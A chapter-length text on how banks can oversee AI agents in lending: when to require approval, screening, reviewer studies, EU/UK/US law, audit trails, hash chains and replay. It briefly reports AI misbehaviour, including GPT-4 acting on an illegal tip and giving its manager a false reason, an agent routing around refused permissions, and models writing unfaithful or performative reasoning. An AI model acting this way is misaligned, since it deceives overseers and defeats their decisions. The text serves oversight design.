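Having a person approve every offer can catch mistakes that nobody predicted. A credit officer might know, for example, that the borrower's biggest customer closed last week, which the records don't show yet. It also makes one named person responsible for each loan. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) rates AI-supported loan approval as high-risk and would have a loan officer make every final decision, including the ordinary ones. A bank that makes 20 business loans a month has time for this, since spending half an hour on each takes ten hours.

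People cannot approve cases one by one as fast as agents produce them. A lender that receives 10,000 small-loan applications a day would need about 104 people working eight-hour shifts to review them at five minutes each. If it hires fewer, they will stop reading the applications. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions went through without any approval prompt. Some users had turned the prompts off because they would otherwise have faced hundreds in a session.

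When people approve only the exceptions, they can spend their time on cases where judgement can change the result. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version, in which software blocks anything an absolute rule forbids, allows what a rule marks as low-risk, and sends the rest to a person. HIIG, a German research institute that studied credit lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. For business loans, *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (Sachan, Miller and Nguyen, 2025) proposes accepting a language model's answer when its measured uncertainty is low and sending the others to an expert. But the system then has to recognise which cases are exceptions. When the research agent read another company's accounts, nothing in the file looked uncertain,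 and the loan would have gone through as a routine case if its collateral had been sufficient.

Checking a sample of decisions afterwards doesn't delay any customer, and a random sample gives the bank a fair estimate of the system's error rate. A bank that reviews only exceptions never learns how many of its routine loans are wrong. Sampling suits small decisions that the bank can reverse, such as an overdraft limit it can lower next month. It works poorly for a £200,000 payout, because the reviewer may find the mistake after the borrower has spent the money.

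The case for having people approve limits also starts from speed. A risk committee might let the system approve loans of up to £50,000 that pass every policy check, with total lending capped at £1 million a day. Electronic trading already works this way, because nobody can read an order that a program sends within a millisecond. The committee can spend a week on one limit, test it on thousands of old applications, and notice effects that don't show up in a single loan, such as too much lending to one industry. On this view, setting limits gives people the control that signing off every case only appears to give.

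Only a person can be held accountable for a departure from policy. Limits work because someone with authority has accepted the consequences of every loan within them, but nobody has done that for an exception. The bank could tell its software to accept collateral of 47.5%, but that would lower the threshold for everybody, and the next borrower might fall just short of it with 47%. A manager who grants an exception has to give a reason specific to that borrower and defend it if the loan goes wrong.

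The two arguments concern different loans, so a bank can accept both. It can approve limits for small loans that meet policy, check a random sample of those loans afterwards, and send every exception to a person. With 20 larger business loans a month, it has little reason not to review them all.

### When a review is worth its cost

For loans that don't have to go to a person, the bank can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. It should refer an offer when

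p × L × d > cost of the review

where p is the chance that the offer contains an error, L is the loss the error would cause, and d is the chance that the reviewer finds it. The mix-up over the accounts cost the bank £4,500 over the term. If 2% of offers contain an error of that size and reviewers find 70% of them:

0.02 × £4,500 × 0.70 = £63

The 2% and 70% figures are assumptions. If an officer's time costs £1 a minute, a 15-minute review costs £15, and the bank should refer the offer.

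A rare error can justify a review if the loss is large enough. Suppose one application in 1,000 is from an invented borrower and would lose the bank the full £200,000. With the same 70% chance of discovery, a review is worth £140. Reviewing a loan only after paying it out can reduce the value of the review. If the bank could by then avoid only a fifth of the £4,500 loss, the review's value would fall from £63 to £12.60.

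The bank should take p from its test results for that kind of loan rather than from the agent's stated confidence, which may be high even when the agent is wrong. L should include losses to the customer. Otherwise the bank would have no reason to look for overcharging, which raises its income until somebody complains. The value of d depends on what the reviewer can see. An officer who reads only the memorandum can't discover that the accounts belong to another company, so d is close to zero however long the officer spends.

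The formula leaves out the sound offers that reviewers refuse by mistake. A customer who goes elsewhere takes the bank's margin with them, which is £5,000 over five years on the example loan. If officers wrongly refuse 1% of sound offers, the average cost is:

0.98 × 0.01 × £5,000 = £49

That reduces the value of the review from £63 to £14, less than its £15 cost. A bank therefore needs to measure wrong refusals as carefully as missed errors.

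### Cases that go to a person whatever the sum

The formula doesn't settle whether a person must approve the example loan. The rule engine has already found the £5,000 shortfall, so a reviewer has no hidden error to find. The shortfall would also add an average of only £100 a year to the bank's default losses (0.02 × £5,000). But a person must still decide whether the bank should accept less collateral than its policy requires.

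Other cases also need a person at any amount:

| Case | Why a person decides |
|---|---|
| Policy exception | Nobody has accepted this risk in advance |
| Offer above the system's delegated authority | The system has no power to commit the bank |
| Missing or contradictory facts | The system would have to guess |
| Document that seems to contain instructions for an AI | Any figure in the file may be false |
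| Suspected money laundering | In the UK, a nominated officer decides whether to report it |
| Customer who contests an automated decision | Data protection law may give the customer a right to human intervention |

The rule engine should make these referrals, so that no agent can skip one because it judges the case too small. Each referral has to reach someone with the right authority, which for the example loan means authority over exceptions.

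### Two ways to spend 500 minutes

Suppose the system prepares 1,000 offers, 20 of them wrong, and staff have 500 minutes to review them. They could look at every offer for 30 seconds. Or software could pick out the 100 most doubtful offers, for instance because a figure changed sharply from last year or two sources disagree, and staff could spend five minutes on each. All the rates in this table are assumptions:

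| | Review everything | Review the screened offers |
|---|---|---|
| Offers reviewed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Time on each | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Wrong offers among them | 20 | 16 |
| Share of those caught | 30% | 70% |
| Wrong offers caught | 6 | 11.2 |
| Wrong offers that get through | 14 | 8.8 |

Screening leaves about nine wrong offers instead of 14. If each costs £4,500, the difference is worth £23,400.

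The result depends mostly on how well the screen selects wrong offers for review. A hundred offers chosen at random would include about two wrong ones, and 18.6 of the 20 wrong offers would still get through. Screening does better than reviewing everything only if the screen selects at least nine of the 20.

Reviewers never see the four wrong offers that the screen misses, and these may be the most dangerous ones. When the same mistake runs through every record in a file, the records agree and the file doesn't look doubtful. The bank could check some of the other 900 offers at random, but it would have to review about 225 for each wrong offer it found. It can test the screen faster by planting errors, as it can with a pair of checking agents.

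Hiring more reviewers for the other 900 offers may not help. Only 0.44% of them are wrong, so a five-minute review would prevent an average loss of about £14. If officers wrongly refused 1% of the sound offers and the bank lost £5,000 each time, that would cost about £50 per review. In the screened group, a review would prevent an average loss of £504, and wrong refusals would cost £42 per review.

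### How well people correct automated advice

Experiments show how far those assumed catch rates can move with the design of the screen. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. In one scenario, the user wanted to send an auditor only summary totals, but several steps earlier the agent had built the attachment from the raw invoices. The recipient, the tool and the file name all looked correct. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

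| What the screen contained | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

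Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Linking the facts seemed to help further, but the adjusted improvement over the plain log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even with the linked screen, volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests and refused 14% of the legitimate ones. If reviewers wrongly refused loans at that rate, reviewing every loan would cost the bank in the earlier calculation far more than it saved.

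A bank would probably get fewer wrong refusals and more missed errors, because perhaps 2% of its offers are wrong rather than half. Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed luggage, has found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly warned its participants that organisations only use systems that perform well, which makes the remaining errors very hard to detect.

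Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracked where each file came from. It did better than the volunteers at the same kind of task, detecting 89.2% of the violations in a separate test. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of runs in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If software can block a mistake, a bank shouldn't rely on a credit officer to catch it.

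The experiment closest to approving limits had less encouraging results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. In another group, a model allowed the actions it classified as harmless and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action.

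People who had to approve or block each action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 54% in the group with model review and 40% in the group with standing rules. Only the difference between 60% and 40% was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

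Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead under standing rules, so the rules themselves were not the main weakness. The "never" rules stopped all 31 actions they covered. A bank that approves limits should therefore write them as firm permissions and prohibitions, because an "ask someone" limit only leaves the decision for a busier moment. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so the bank can't judge a design by asking staff whether they feel in control.

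Lending professionals made the opposite mistake and ignored good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a European Commission experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues with 1,411 banking and human resources staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and the bankers earned more if the borrower they chose had repaid more in an earlier game. Some participants had no AI advice, while others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans.

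Participants followed the two models equally often, although the researchers had told them which one could lead them to discriminate. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but on average they earned no more than people who had no advice. Without AI, participants tended to favour women. The fair model removed that bias, and the generic model turned it into a bias against women. The fair model did not reduce bias over nationality.

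The experiment involved stakes of only a few euros and gave six facts about each applicant, so a credit officer with a full file may behave differently. Still, it undermines the idea that adding a human removes a model's bias. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the most worrying case for discrimination: the model predicts, with low confidence, that an applicant will repay, and the lender overrides it and refuses the loan. If lenders do this more often for one group, human review makes the system less fair than the model alone.

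### What the reviewer needs to see

Hossain and colleagues built their linked screen on four principles, which fit the example loan well. The screen should show the credit officer the policy's exact wording on the restriction, which requires collateral of at least 50%. It should show the exact action, an offer of £200,000 for five years at 8.0%, and the approval should lapse if any of those terms change. A single statement should explain the combined effect, which is that the bank would lend £200,000 against £95,000 of collateral, £5,000 less than policy requires. The screen should also link each fact to its source and mark any missing evidence. Software should fill in these facts from the record, since an agent's own account of its work may leave out the step that went wrong.

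A good summary still has limits. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers with the linked screen approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests, the same number as volunteers with the plain log. The summary also won't mention a problem that the bank's software fails to detect, and a tidy screen may make the officer less likely to look further.

More explanation can also make people worse at finding errors. In an FCA study, *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), 8,860 UK adults each judged five credit decisions as if they were the applicant. Some decisions used wrong data and some used faulty logic. Participants who were told more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident, but on average their judgement was worse. A list of all the data available to the algorithm helped people notice when it had ignored something relevant,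 but made them worse at spotting an incorrect figure. The researchers suggest that errors are harder to find among more facts, and that people who know the algorithm's rule may check whether it followed the rule instead of whether the rule makes sense.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) similarly found, in a small pilot on peer-to-peer lending, that people tended to be worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones when the advice came with a predicted outcome for the loan. Credit officers know more than either group of participants, so the bank should test its screen on its own staff. It could try one view for checking inputs, with each figure next to its source, and another for checking the reasoning.

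*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's recommendation, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. For the example loan, the officer could read the accounts and the valuation, write down whether an exception seems justified, and only then open the memorandum. This takes too long for a £5,000 loan, but it is practical for 20 business loans a month. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action. A credit officer should know whether approval only sends an indicative letter or commits the bank.

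### Finding out whether reviewers are checking

Rubber-stamping means approving cases without checking them. A bank can look for it in the override rate, the share of the system's proposals that reviewers refuse or change. If 2% of offers are wrong and an officer catches 70% of them, the officer should refuse about 1.4% of all offers. An officer who checks this well would still approve 100 in a row about 24% of the time, so a run of that length is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The same officer would approve 300 in a row only about 1.5% of the time.

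But a low override rate could also mean that the system is better than the bank thought. The bank can test which explanation is right by seeding errors among the real cases, such as a valuation of £105,000 where the valuer's report gives £95,000, and counting how many the officer catches. Software must keep these false offers from reaching a customer. Officers should know that the bank does this, but not which cases it has altered.

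The result also gives the bank a measured value of d for its routing formula. If one officer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so it makes sense to combine results across the team before changing the referral rules. The bank should also keep seeded errors fairly rare. If a tenth of all cases contained one, officers would be more alert than usual and the measured rate would be too high.

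A high override rate isn't necessarily good either. The bank should have a second officer judge a sample of approvals and overrides without seeing the first decision. It should also compare override rates between groups of customers. Decision times are useful too, because an officer who takes 20 seconds to approve a memorandum that takes four minutes to read hasn't read it all.

When officers approve offers without reviewing them properly, the cause is often their working conditions rather than the officers themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. An officer with 60 offers to clear by five o'clock will approve most of them. The bank should base each officer's caseload on how long a proper review takes, and refer fewer offers if it doesn't have enough staff.

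Officers also need to be able to refuse without damaging their careers. An officer whose bonus depends on loan volume has a reason to overlook the missing £5,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding the system should never count against someone's productivity, and that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong. In interviews after the lending experiment, participants told Gaudeul and colleagues that they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

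A refusal also has to stop the loan. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If the credit officer refuses the exception, the system shouldn't be able to send the same £200,000 request to a more lenient colleague or resubmit it as two loans of £100,000. The software should attach the refusal to the borrower's file and show it to whoever handles the next request.

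### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Under Article 26, the firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

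Like the Act's other high-risk duties, these start in December 2027. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every loan, so a bank could comply by approving limits and monitoring the results, as long as its staff can step in. *Better together*, an academic analysis of the Act, describes correcting AI bias as one purpose of human oversight. Gaudeul and colleagues' results suggest that a bank can't rely on reviewers to correct bias and should test their decisions for it along with the model's.

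Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be a solely automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply when a loan officer signs each decision but always follows the score.

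In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists Article 22 among the grounds. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's software suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, and that the authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber said it would appeal.

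Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the UK's move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not cover earlier decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the firm must tell them about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

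In March, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on meaningful human involvement in decisions. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), the reviewer must understand the system, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the result before the firm applies it. Spot checks are not enough because a person must review every decision, including those outside the sample. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either.

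The draft lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. It also distinguishes evaluating a person from applying a rule that a human has already set. A lender could argue that a fixed collateral test on a sole trader's loan only applies such a rule, but a refusal based on an estimated probability of default involves evaluating the applicant.

The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions isn't final. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply that concept inconsistently.

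The UK rights belong to individuals. Like the AI Act's credit rules, they cover a sole trader but not the company in the example. If an officer spends only 30 seconds on each sole trader's application, the bank would struggle to show that the review is meaningful. The bank would be safer treating the decisions as solely automated, providing the four safeguards, and keeping enough trained staff to reconsider cases that customers contest.

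## Keeping a record from which a decision can be reconstructed

When a customer contests a decision, staff can reconsider it properly only if they can find out how the system reached it. They need an audit trail, a record from which someone can reconstruct and check the decision. An auditor or a court may need the same record years later, after the bank has replaced the model and the credit officer has left. The bank has to collect it during the work, because nobody can later recover a message that wasn't logged.

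### What to store for each offer

| What to store | On the example loan |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their sources | Copies of the accounts, the valuation and the credit report, each with its origin and date |
| Versions | The language model and its settings, each agent's instructions, the default model and the policy |
| Tool calls and results | The research agent's search of the company register, and what the register returned |
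| Messages between agents | The file as the default model received it, with any conditions attached |
| Checks | The collateral check, failed at 47.5%, and every check the loan passed |
| Approver | The credit officer's name, authority over exceptions, decision and reason |
| What the approver saw | The memorandum and the approval screen, exactly as they appeared |
| Final terms | The amount, length, rate and collateral, and the signed acceptance |

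Banks can easily forget to record what the approver saw. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an approval screen that shows "Update customer record" when the agent is about to change a live database directly. If the bank stores only the approver's click, it can't tell later whether the approver ignored a £5,000 shortfall or never saw it.

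Ordinary software that sits between the agents and their tools should write these entries, because if an agent wrote them itself, the bank would have only the agent's account of its work. *KYA* (2026) proposes a log of this kind, which stores the text of each prompt and response, the exact arguments of each tool call (such as the database query an agent tried to run) and every human approval. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, distinguishes an agent's own account from three stronger kinds of evidence: internal records, repetition of the work, and confirmation from outside the firm. The survey proposes a record in which only one field depends on the agent's own account.

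### Four agents and four databases

A bank can store all of this and still be unable to explain a decision. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical mortgage lender with four agents, which assess credit, verify income, value the property and make the final decision. An applicant asks to borrow $340,000. The credit agent estimates that debt payments will take up 32% of the applicant's income, but the income agent calculates 35.3% from payslips and tax forms. The property agent values the home at $398,000, so the loan is 85.4% of the home's value, and the fourth agent approves it. Each agent writes a detailed entry in its own database.

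Six months later, an examiner asks how the lender reached its decision. The examiner can find the entries because all four databases use the same application number, but the entries don't show why the debt figure rose, whether anyone noticed, or how the change affected the approval. In Nguyen and colleagues' invented scenario, reconstructing the file takes 4.5 hours, compared with half an hour from a unified log. For a sample of 500 loans, that is 2,250 hours instead of 250. Nobody has measured these times, but missing links between entries would cause trouble at any lender that let each team build its own log.

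Timestamps can't replace the links. Clocks on different machines may differ by several seconds, and entries can reach a central log in the wrong order. Even a correct order doesn't show that one agent used another's result.

Every entry needs a case identifier that all components share and a list of the earlier entries it relied on. The software that assembles an agent's input can fill in this list, because it supplies those entries. The list then shows what the agent received, although the agent may not have used all of it.

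*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested how much organisation matters, using 44 records of agents that develop trading strategies. The auditor, a language model, had to find specific pieces of evidence. When the records were arranged by stage and linked, it found all the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were left unorganised and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and no decisions could be replayed in either case. The replay reran the financial tests but reused a saved judgement from a language model, so it doesn't show that the model would make the same judgement again.

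### Tracing the 7.55% price

Suppose the research agent has opened the accounts of a similarly named company, and the bank does not yet compare registration numbers. The loan goes out at 7.55% instead of 8.0%. A year later the borrower's new accounts look much weaker than the old ones, and an auditor opens case 2041:

| Entry | Source | Content | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application software | £200,000 for five years, company number ending 317 | None |
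| 2 | Research agent's tool call | Accounts from the company register, company number ending 862 | 1 |
| 3 | Research agent's tool call | Valuer's report, £95,000 | 1 |
| 4 | Research agent | Borrower's turnover, debts and cash flow | 1, 2 |
| 5 | Default model, version 7 | 1% a year, 45% loss on default | 4 |
| 6 | Pricing software | 4.5% + 0.45% + 1.0% + 1.1% + 0.5% = 7.55% | 5, and the day's cost table |
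| 7 | Rule engine, policy version 12 | Collateral 47.5%, fail | 1, 3 |
| 8 | Drafting agent | Letter and memorandum | 4, 6, 7 |
| 9 | Credit officer | Exception approved, with the reason and a copy of the screen | 8 |

The auditor starts with the approval and follows the list back through the memorandum to the price. Expected loss in entry 6 is only 0.45%, because entry 5 gives a 1% probability of default. Entry 5 relied on the figures in entry 4, which came from the accounts in entry 2. Those accounts belong to a different company, whose number ends in 862, while the applicant's ends in 317. The auditor can run the applicant's own accounts through version 7 of the default model, which gives a 2% probability of default, and recalculate the price as 8.0%.

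The bank can also follow the links forwards from the wrong accounts. Entries 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 all depend on those accounts, so the bank has to reconsider each entry, including the officer's approval. Entry 7 doesn't depend on them, so the collateral result stands. The bank can also search for any other case that used the same document.

### What a hash chain can prove

The auditor needs to know that nobody has altered these entries since the system wrote them. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log in which each entry's hash covers its own contents and the hash of the entry before it:

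hash of entry 6 = SHA-256(contents of entry 6 + hash of entry 5)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Suppose someone wants to hide the underpricing and changes 7.55% to 8.0% in entry 6. When the auditor's software recalculates the chain, the hash of entry 6 no longer matches the recorded one. If the culprit replaces that hash too, entry 7 no longer matches, because its hash was calculated from the old one. To hide the change, the culprit would have to recalculate the hash of every later entry too.

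An administrator who controls the whole database can rewrite the log's hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a control system for agents, lets the operator copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. A rewritten chain would no longer match that copy. The copy also reveals whether someone has deleted the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain with no visible fault. If the bank makes a copy every hour, an administrator could still rewrite the entries added since the last copy.

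A hash chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Entry 4 described the wrong company from the start, and the chain would preserve that mistake. It also can't reveal an event that no system logged. To check whether an entry is true, the auditor has to compare it with a source outside the log, such as the company register or the valuer's own copy of the report.

### What an auditor can replay

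The auditor could recalculate the price because the default model, pricing software and rule engine give the same output for the same input, provided the bank has kept the old versions. An agent may give different outputs for the same input because language models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely ones. Turning off the randomness doesn't guarantee identical text, because small rounding differences arise when a supplier's computers process a request alongside other customers' requests. In a 2025 test, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different texts. The supplier may also have changed the model without notice, so *AI Agent Observability in Finance* recommends that firms record its version and settings to help explain any difference.

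Replaying a decision depends on the data as much as the model. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes between giving an agent the saved results of its original tool calls and letting it call the tools again. The saved results let the auditor test whether the research agent would accept the other company's accounts a second time. If the agent calls the tools again, it might fetch the right accounts and produce a file that leads to 8.0%, and the auditor would miss the weakness.

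The same framework compares the tools an agent used and their order, as well as its decision. An agent might refer the example loan in two runs but open the valuation report in only one. An auditor who compared only the decisions would miss this difference.

A newer model's training data can also include events that happened after the decision. If the borrower fails in 2028 and the auditor replays the decision on a model trained in 2029, the model may rate the loan as risky because its training data covers the failure. The record should therefore include the original model's training cutoff date.

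An agent can give a different answer on replay even if the record is accurate. The auditor could run the agent 20 times on the saved inputs. If it refers the case 19 times, the original referral was typical. If it refers the case only 11 times, chance may have decided the original referral, and the auditor can report that as a finding. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* proposes that auditors replay a sample of decisions and report how often the results match and why the others differ.

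### When an agent's reasons are not the real ones

The log will also contain explanations written by the agents. In the stock-trading simulation described earlier, GPT-4 acted on an illegal tip and then gave its manager a different reason. An explanation can also be wrong without any intent to deceive, since a model generates it the same way it generates any other text. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites research that found models' self-explanations are tuned to sound plausible, which makes them somewhat less accurate.

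Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the output. In a common test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

In a 2025 experiment, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, acknowledged the influence of the professor hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. The same year, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic averaged over several types of hint and found rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate for such models below 20%, which was true in many of Anthropic's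 settings but not on average.

DeepSeek-R1's two scores show how much the result depends on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, notes in its review of earlier work that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. All these models are now old. A bank can measure its own agent's faithfulness with the matched applications it uses to test for discrimination. If changing the director's name changes the file, staff can check whether the agent's reasoning mentions the name.

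Reasoning can also mislead by continuing after the model has settled on its answer. Boppana and colleagues (2026, cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 2026) call this "performative" reasoning. A credit officer might read a page that appears to weigh the evidence for and against an exception when the model had chosen its recommendation in the first few lines. The final answer can also omit something in the reasoning, a gap that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines. The bank should therefore store both the reasoning and the final answer if its supplier provides them.

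### Why logged reasoning is still worth keeping

Some researchers think these results make written reasoning look less useful than it is. A model can use a professor's hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to work through a long problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two studies from 2025 that found written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. If an agent reconciles 40 bank transactions step by step and gets the total wrong, its written steps probably show where the error occurred.

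An admission is also much stronger evidence than silence. If the research agent writes that it treated the valuation as £100,000 because the team was behind on its target, the bank should investigate at once, but the bank learns little about that loan if the agent writes nothing of the kind.

Silence becomes more informative over many cases. Suppose an improper influence affects 20 loans, and the agent mentions it 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints. If the mentions are independent, the chance of finding at least one is:

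1 − 0.75²⁰ = 99.7%

For a single loan the chance is only 25%. Searching the reasoning across the whole portfolio is therefore a good way to discover a widespread problem, though it will fail if the agent never mentions that kind of influence. If the search finds a suspected factor, the bank can change that factor in a saved case and replay the case to see whether the result changes.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

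American lenders have to give refused applicants accurate reasons, so they can't treat an agent's explanation as only a clue to how it decided. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes Regulation B, which requires the reasons to be specific, include the principal ones, and "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Firms with annual revenue of up to $1 million have much the same rights as consumers, while larger firms get written reasons if they ask within 60 days.

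If the rule engine refused an American version of the example loan, entry 7 would show the reason, which is that the collateral is 47.5% of the loan and the policy requires 50%. If the default model led to the refusal, the bank could calculate which factors moved the model's score. If a language model refused the loan, the reason it gave might be weak cash flow when the director's address had actually caused the refusal. The bank would then unknowingly send an inaccurate notice. In the safest design, only rules, a statistical model or a person can refuse a loan, and a language model can only put the recorded reasons into plain English.

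Choosing which reasons to list is difficult even when the decision comes from a statistical model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an applicant has high debts and a history of late payments, and the model would refuse the application for either reason. A notice that lists only the debts passes a test of sufficiency, because the model would refuse on the debts alone. It fails a test of comprehensiveness, which removes the debts from the application, because the model still refuses on the late payments.

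Shanklin and colleagues also examined a procedure that an American bank proposed. It scores each possible set of reasons by how much its factors contributed to the model's output on average. They concluded that the purpose of the notice justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open. A lender should therefore write down which test it uses and why before sending any notices.

A refusal notice can be accurate and still not help the applicant. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to be useful. But *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* points out that if a loan fails five independent rules and the notice lists four, the applicant could fix all four and still be refused. The audit trail should include every failed rule, so that staff can give a complete answer when the applicant asks what to change.

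The log also needs to record the source of each fact. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the rights of a borrower refused after a review of rental history depend on how the lender obtained that history. A log that stores the rent payments without their source can't show which rights apply.

The CFPB has withdrawn some of its advice on refusal notices, but the regulation remains in force. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), the CFPB said that its sample checklist of reasons would often not be specific enough for lenders that use AI. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists the circular among the documents withdrawn in May 2025. NCLC's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) notes that the CFPB did not dispute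 the content of any of them. None of the 2026 changes to Regulation B listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal notices.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the CFPB issued a new circular in May 2026 making lenders fully responsible for the reasons their algorithms produce. The description closely matches a 2022 circular that the CFPB had withdrawn, so a lender should find the 2026 circular itself before citing it. The duty to give accurate reasons doesn't depend on either circular.

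### How long to keep the record

From December 2027, the EU AI Act requires providers to build automatic event logging into high-risk credit-scoring systems. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the Act doesn't list the fields a credit system has to record. Providers and the firms that use these systems must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

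Six months is far too short for a loan, and other laws set longer periods:

| Law | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
| US Regulation B | Applications and the information used to judge them | 25 months for consumers, usually 12 for small firms |
| UK money-laundering regulations | Identity checks, and records needed to reconstruct a transaction | Five years after the customer relationship ends |
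| English limitation law | Time limit for suing over a contract, which is not itself a duty to keep records | Six years, or 12 if the contract is a deed |

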